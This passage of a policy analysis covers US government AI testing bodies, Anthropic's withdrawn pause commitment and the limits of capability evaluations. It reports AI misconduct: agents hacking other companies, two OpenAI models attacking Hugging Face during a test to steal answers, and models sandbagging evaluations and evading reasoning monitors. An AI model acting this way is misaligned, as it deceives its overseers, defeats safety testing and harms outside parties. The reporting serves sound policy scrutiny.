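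The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of designing the process. NIST's director, representing the Commerce Department, was only one of the officials they had to consult. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. But the classified tests concern hacking, so they do not replace CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons.

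The process may be less voluntary than it looks. In June the administration forced Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Developers that saw this have good reason to accept the government's invitation. Five Democratic senators called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a framework set out in law.

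CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But according to Transformer, CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president.

The administration had completed the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in the autumn the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after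 a lawsuit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the framework's testing CAISI does.

### The September accord and the third name

In September 2026, Trump reached a voluntary safety pact with leading AI developers, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, calls the pact the Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's new term for AI, and puts the number of developers at six. The developers agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their systems from hacking in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

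The accord is stronger than the 2023 White House commitments in one respect, because it gives outside auditors a role. But the government has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to AP's November report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AP also points out that developers can limit what private evaluators see, or stop using them.

In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws. The four officials Trump named to lead the Force come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none from the Commerce Department.

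By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That day Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By 8 November, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to AP.

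### What continued and what stopped

CAISI has continued its evaluations and research, according to the Journal in June and Transformer's sources in July. But its contribution is hard to see, because OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies could not mention, or none worth listing.

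Publication of test results was disrupted most. In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop issuing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order. NIST still published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, so AP's statement in November that the unit had "stopped publishing its research" is slightly too strong. The detailed report covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI judged the model's general abilities similar to those of an American model released about six months earlier, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help users develop hacking tools.

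By late November the unit had posted no later assessment on its page, although American companies had since released several more capable models. The halt has therefore lasted well past the framework's completion in August, the last action the order required. A report on a Chinese model also does little for safety plans that need an independent account of American models.

The unit has also become less independent, although it never had much legal protection. The White House has removed one director and gained a say over the staff. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but so few results have been published that outsiders would have difficulty noticing.

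The work on standards has held up best. In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a guide to incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. Its ten voluntary practices cover monitoring agents, shutting them down, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. By early December NIST was also seeking comments on CAISSI's draft guide to measuring "uplift" (roughly, how much a model adds to what people could do without it), with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Such voluntary guidance doesn't delay any company's release, which may be why it has met less resistance than published test results.

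CAISSI was not among the agencies that issued an important announcement on 2 December. The national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The NSA is an obvious authority on codes, but NIST, which writes the federal cryptography standards, was not an issuing agency either.

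### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute the unit's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, to the detriment of privacy and civil rights.

Others argued that the unit could gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that the three officials were moved closer to decision-makers because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The events of June support this argument. CAISI had tested Anthropic's model, but the decision depended on access to the president, which the unit's leaders lacked.

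Britain's institute shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still be useful to outsiders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Developers still cite its findings in their safety documents. But it has far more money than the American unit and more than three times the staff. AP gives the American unit's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan to that, for a total of about $15 million, and puts British funding at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

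The American unit's closeness to the government has probably made officials more likely to listen to it. It has not yet helped people outside the government, who need published results. The unit's senior staff are now due to report to the office that ordered it to stop publishing. The critics have the stronger case until CAISI publishes a critical assessment of an American model.

### Weak points visible from the start

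Planners applying ABP in November 2023 could have seen from public information that the institute's role was vulnerable. It had no founding statute, and a presidential election was a year away. It belonged to a single department, whose purpose is to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers now think this purpose conflicts with safety testing and have discussed moving the unit to the Department of Energy or another department. The institute's budget was also so small that a few resignations could do real damage. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer described in July as the unit's head of AI safety, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

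Anyone who needed public test results depended on this assumption, because without those results the main evidence about a model came from the company selling it. The assumption mattered less to a developer that only wanted a second opinion before release, because private testing continued.

The 2025 renaming was a poor warning sign, since people could read it as a new slogan or as a change of purpose. A better one would have been a deadline for the unit to publish an assessment, say 60 days after each major American release. The deleted announcement in May 2026 was a clear sign that the White House controlled what the unit could publish, but it came only about a month before the order to stop.

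A statute was the main way to protect this assumption, and Congress has considered one. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would write the unit's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Either bill would make the unit harder to sideline, but to restore the published assessments, the law would also need to require a public, unclassified summary of each evaluation by a set date.

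Some safeguards against the institute losing its role did not need Congress. The agreements of August 2024 could have required each developer to include the institute's findings in its own safety report if the institute had not published them within a set time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. As another safeguard, it proposes bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money. These centres could catch technical errors, but they work under Pentagon contracts and might not be free to publish.

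Britain's institute is the best existing backup because it has the skills and does not answer to the White House. But the US government could cut off its access to models. The June controls barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models, and as written, that included British testers. Anyone whose plan relies on Britain's institute should therefore seek a written exemption for allied governments' testers before the next such order.

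## The assumption that rivals and governments will follow: Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's best-known safety plan relied on governments and rival companies to follow its lead. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 because it no longer expected others to accept similar limits.

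### The rule of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level matches a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

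Some safeguards, mostly security against the theft of a model's weights, had to be in place before training could continue, and others before release. If Anthropic could not meet these requirements in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the real danger level. Suppose that level is 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model that just avoids triggering them at 99 units would next be tested at 396, still below 600. If a model triggered the tests before the security measures were ready, training would stop. It could resume once the measures were in place, or if Anthropic found that the test had been too cautious. If a model had already passed the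 danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

### Four hopes for the policy

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it described four ways in which it had hoped the original would reduce risk:

1. Anthropic's staff would treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and would therefore build them faster.
2. Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws.
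3. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
4. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, governments would see the danger and help.

Anthropic could create the internal pressure by itself, but the rest of the plan depended on others. Government help mattered most in the long run. Without it, the company might face requirements it could not meet and a pause with no obvious end.

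Anthropic judged that the internal pressure had worked. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It also counted it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks and note that laws in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

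However, rivals were more willing to publish similar frameworks than to stop. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but does not require them to pause. The AI Safety Index reported that by mid-2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause.

Anthropic had less success with shared evidence. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It was also disappointed by governments, writing that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth and that safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. It now saw government engagement as a "long-term project" that would not happen by itself as AI improved.

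This verdict soon looked a little too pessimistic. Within about three months, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had helped move the White House back towards testing models before release. A government had acted in response to a dangerous capability, much as Anthropic had hoped in 2023. But the process that Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary and mainly covers hacking, so it would not have made a rival join Anthropic in a pause.

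### The argument for dropping the pause

Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic points out that the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. It argues that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if it had kept going. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

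The company also argued that it could not build some safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that grades the security of model weights. One standard in the report, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers even when they make a target their top priority. The report describes SL5 as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It preferred to rewrite the policy before its models reached those levels.

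Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Withholding that declaration could have given the public a false picture of the risk.

The RAND example supports the argument less than it appears to, because even for the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 in version 3.0, one level below SL5. Its previous policy required at least protection against state-level thieves for such models, and Anthropic expected that they might need more. The important question is therefore whether one company could reach SL4 alone, which Anthropic does not answer in its announcement.

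The claim that a lone pause could backfire is more convincing, but whether it holds depends on who pauses. A company far behind the leaders would change little by stopping. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, so its rivals were partly racing to keep up with it, and a pause might have slowed them too.

### What replaced it

Anthropic turned some of its old commitments into measures it plans to take regardless of what others do, and the rest into recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to promote the recommendations but does not promise to follow them if others don't.

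| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
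| Having the access and skill to carry out serious sabotage, for example of the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers leading states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

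Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and sabotage. It expects to "lead the industry" on automated research, potentially the most dangerous ability on the list, but cannot guarantee how safe its models will be.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are public but are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal is to find flaws in its safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to propose a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risks grow. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that it had met two goals, by launching its "moonshot" security projects and by finishing an internal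 report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were early steps that did little to change the models' security.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the same danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which must also describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

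Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up top-level research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete copy of the report, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

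An appendix still contains a limited promise to pause. If Anthropic has such a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay until it does.

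The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 2026. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover. Later that month it strengthened the policy by letting the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new weapons. In July it restricted the complete Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees, although all staff with regular clearance had previously been due to see them. This weakened a useful check, because Anthropic had named wide staff access as a protection against excessive redaction.

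Under the July version, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, which comes close to meeting the second test. But the remaining promise to pause also requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, which would be hard to show while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar ability.

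### How binding the promise was

The 2023 policy already contained an escape clause. Anthropic wrote that it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help prevent it. The company would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments. But a footnote said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

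In October 2024 Anthropic adopted something close to that excuse. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In that case it would also acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The changelog describes 11 notable changes, but not this one. Version 2.2 (2025) kept the clause, but still described the policy in its first sentence as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

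People who considered the promise binding can point to how Anthropic and its employees described it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalling employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

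Others stress that Anthropic always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval. In its launch post, Anthropic (2023) wrote only that the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the company would never change them. Another employee, Drake Thomas, says that no version of the policy made clear what a "commitment" was. But he concedes that many staff, himself included, made the promise sound much firmer than it turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn.

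The text supports both readings, because Anthropic specified what would trigger a pause but left itself free to change the trigger. However, it wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level. A reader at the time had good reason to expect Anthropic to adjust the pause rule, but not to remove it.

### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz objects that other people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, so the company should lose some of their trust for withdrawing it. He now treats its new commitments as statements of intent. He does not argue that Anthropic should have paused just because it had promised to, and he credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break its word. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable but thinks Anthropic should never have published it.

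Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment. On regulation, he replies that the aim was to show that such commitments worked, so that governments would write them into law.

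Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky argues that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had sometimes chosen badly. Williams and Freund quote him acknowledging that dropping the implied promise to pause is the biggest change in the new version. They add that he stressed how much effort even the ASL-3 protections had taken.

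Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when this was untrue. Anthropic chose the third, which they prefer, and openly dropped the promise while adding other measures. This is a good argument for honesty, but the same temptation remains in version 3.0, because Anthropic can still justify a release by pointing to the danger from its rivals. The main new protection is that the board and the trust have to agree.

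Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The change also removes a useful signal. If a leading developer stopped work, governments would have strong reason to think the danger was serious, whereas a report that admits to high risk while the release goes ahead will attract much less attention. Chris Painter of METR similarly worries that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow slowly without ever setting off an alarm. Williams and Freund are less concerned than they might be, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional.

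They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Karnofsky says that sufficient regulation does not look likely and that "overreaching" can do harm. A reader of his post, quoted by Mowshowitz, answered that political will depends partly on what frontier developers tell the public. This is fair, because few people have more influence over how governments see AI than the heads of these companies. If David Sacks is right that Anthropic wrote the draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, the company has since partly met the objection.

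### OpenAI's clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

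OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause. Anthropic's clause could apply before a rival had crossed a threshold, and it set no minimum for the safeguards that remained. But only Anthropic promised to press for regulation if it used its clause. OpenAI's minimum also provides little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards. While both clauses were in force, a single careless company could have given OpenAI and Anthropic grounds to lower their standards.

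### Whether the escape clause was a hedge

Anthropic rewrote its plan when it stopped believing that others would follow, which makes that assumption load-bearing in ABP's terms. The 2024 clause shows that the company already considered the part about rivals vulnerable. The clause was useful because it made an implicit assumption explicit.

However, the clause was not really a hedging action, because it required nothing until a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Even the promised effort to persuade the US government would begin only then, probably too late. The clause prepared Anthropic to stay competitive without preparing anyone for the danger. It may also have made the failure slightly more likely, by showing rivals that Anthropic might lower its standards if they ignored their own.

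The 2023 policy contained a much better hedge, a promise that Anthropic would manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Cash reserves and flexible contracts would have made it easier for the company to survive a pause, even if no rival joined it. By version 2.2, Anthropic had dropped the financial promise, leaving internal procedures for pausing and a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". By the time it listed on the stock market in November 2026, the company had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate.

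Signs that governments would not follow were public well before 2026:

- In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols.
- In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order.
- In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the AI Safety Institute a new name and a more pro-industry mission.

In February 2025, the Midas Project found that most of the Seoul signatories were falling short of their commitments, which was also a warning about rivals.

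Some people at Anthropic had noticed the problem. Thomas says that staff had wide access to an early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, but that there was no single moment of decision. The pause commitment stayed in the public policy for another 13 months.

In 2023, Anthropic could have chosen a signpost, such as whether any federal law required comparable safeguards by the time its first model needed ASL-3 protection. No such law existed when that happened in May 2025. Anthropic could then have told the public that the pause depended on what others did, and asked rivals for matching promises that each company could check. Instead, the policy it published that month left the pause commitment unchanged.

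## The assumption that tests will show when a danger line is crossed

Anthropic's pause commitment depended on rivals and governments, but also on measuring what its models could do, since the company could not otherwise know when to pause. Every safety framework with capability thresholds requires such measurements.

Such a framework works only if three things are true. The threshold has to be clear enough that people with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed it. The model's test score has to reflect what it could do outside the test. And the result has to arrive before the company decides whether to continue training or release the model.

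### Tests that can only rule danger out

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. As long as models failed the company's quick tests of biological knowledge, it could argue that they would give little help to someone making a weapon. By 2026 they passed most of these tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. It had no strong argument that the risk was high either, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a beginner through it. The safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy did little to help when a test gave no definite answer.

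OpenAI had the same difficulty testing for hacking ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a programming model released that February, explains how OpenAI applied this definition. The company studied past attacks that did severe harm, concluded that they all required three skills, and chose a test for each skill.

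| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced flaws and exploiting them | Professional hacking puzzles | Same level as its successor | Same level as its predecessor | Planning and running a realistic campaign |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | Flaws in operating systems and other software |
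| Carrying out an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios | Well-defended targets and the clutter of a real network |

OpenAI regards strong results on all three tests as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, so a model that does well on all of them may or may not be High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

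OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench, the threshold was somewhere between 87 and 90 percent, a gap of only about one of the 34 challenges it ran. The security company Irregular then tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex on its own multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

Thresholds are easiest to apply while models are still well short of them. OpenAI also tests whether models could do the work of a good mid-career research engineer, which is its High threshold for AI that improves AI. In one test, a model has to diagnose 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on this test than its predecessor, and OpenAI ruled out that the model had reached High.

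A test stops being useful when models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. OpenAI used to report results on high-school and college-level hacking puzzles, but as models improved it kept only the professional ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model then scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also had experts assess Astra's attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. From all this evidence, it concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level.

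### What a small test budget hides

A model's failure on a test shows that it is below a danger line only if it failed because it lacks the ability. Models work through a task by producing text, which is measured in tokens. Testers usually limit the number of tokens to save money. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that such limits can make models look much weaker than they are.

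The institute gave models different token budgets and recorded how their scores changed. About 8 percent of its short hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took as many as 50 million. One longer exercise, a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute's earlier estimates had used 2.5 million tokens per task, too few for any of these models to complete the exercise.

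The institute found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which most resemble the sustained campaigns OpenAI worries about. For the best recent models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of hacking task they could complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours to about 14.

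Small token budgets also understate how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the institute's trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. If task length doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one.

Larger budgets help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. They made little difference on a test of medical conversations. The institute's finding therefore casts more doubt on reassuring results about hacking than on reassuring results about advice that a model can't try out.

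Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which can change how they behave. They can also fail tests on purpose. The research organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without alerting the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, so the results don't show that it tends to hide its abilities.

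### Results that arrive too late

Better evidence usually takes longer to collect. Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial to learn more about biological risk by testing practical laboratory work rather than written answers. The results were still ambiguous, and Anthropic said a major reason was the length of such studies, because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A clear finding that an older model helped people make something dangerous would still have been useful, because a stronger model would probably help at least as much, but a finding that it did not help would be weak evidence about later models.

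Hacking tests are quicker, but models are also improving quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. It designated its first Critical model, Astra, less than seven months later, on 1 September, and released it on 3 September. The test result came in time for the release decision, but OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and most of Astra's development was already over.

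In July 2026, a cybersecurity test itself caused harm when the two OpenAI models taking it attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections from models while it experiments with them. Testers have a good reason to do this, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. But a company then needs strong containment before it knows how dangerous the model is.

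### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex led to a public argument within days. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model rated High extensively for its own work. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

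The accusation was also a legal one, because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Morrison Foerster (2025) put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. But in the model's safety report, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could think the safeguards applied to every High model. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions.

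Several critics did not accept that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted it had not followed it. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording clear. OpenAI's explanation would have been more convincing if it had come before the first release the rule applied to.

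Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it had no good way to apply the rule. It said that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its internal experts then confirmed the conclusion. The evidence was mixed. The model solved none of Irregular's scenarios, which supported OpenAI's conclusion, but testers at the US government's CAISI saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

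OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It added safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High capability level in hacking. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards. The company did monitor its employees' use of the model and saw little sign of misalignment, but it acknowledged that this monitoring happened after the fact and so could not prevent harm.

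After the July attack, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the models involved had plainly worked on their own for a long time, so OpenAI could not use its February defence for them. But those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't prove that OpenAI had misjudged the earlier model.

Johnston and others also thought the July models might have reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can meet the definition by developing attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston conceded that this phrase left room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. A model can also qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given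 only a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It later called Astra, which had no part in the attack, the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not rated the July models Critical.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the February charge. The attorney general's office told Nolan at the time that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and that no court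 had yet ruled on it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

### Acting before proof

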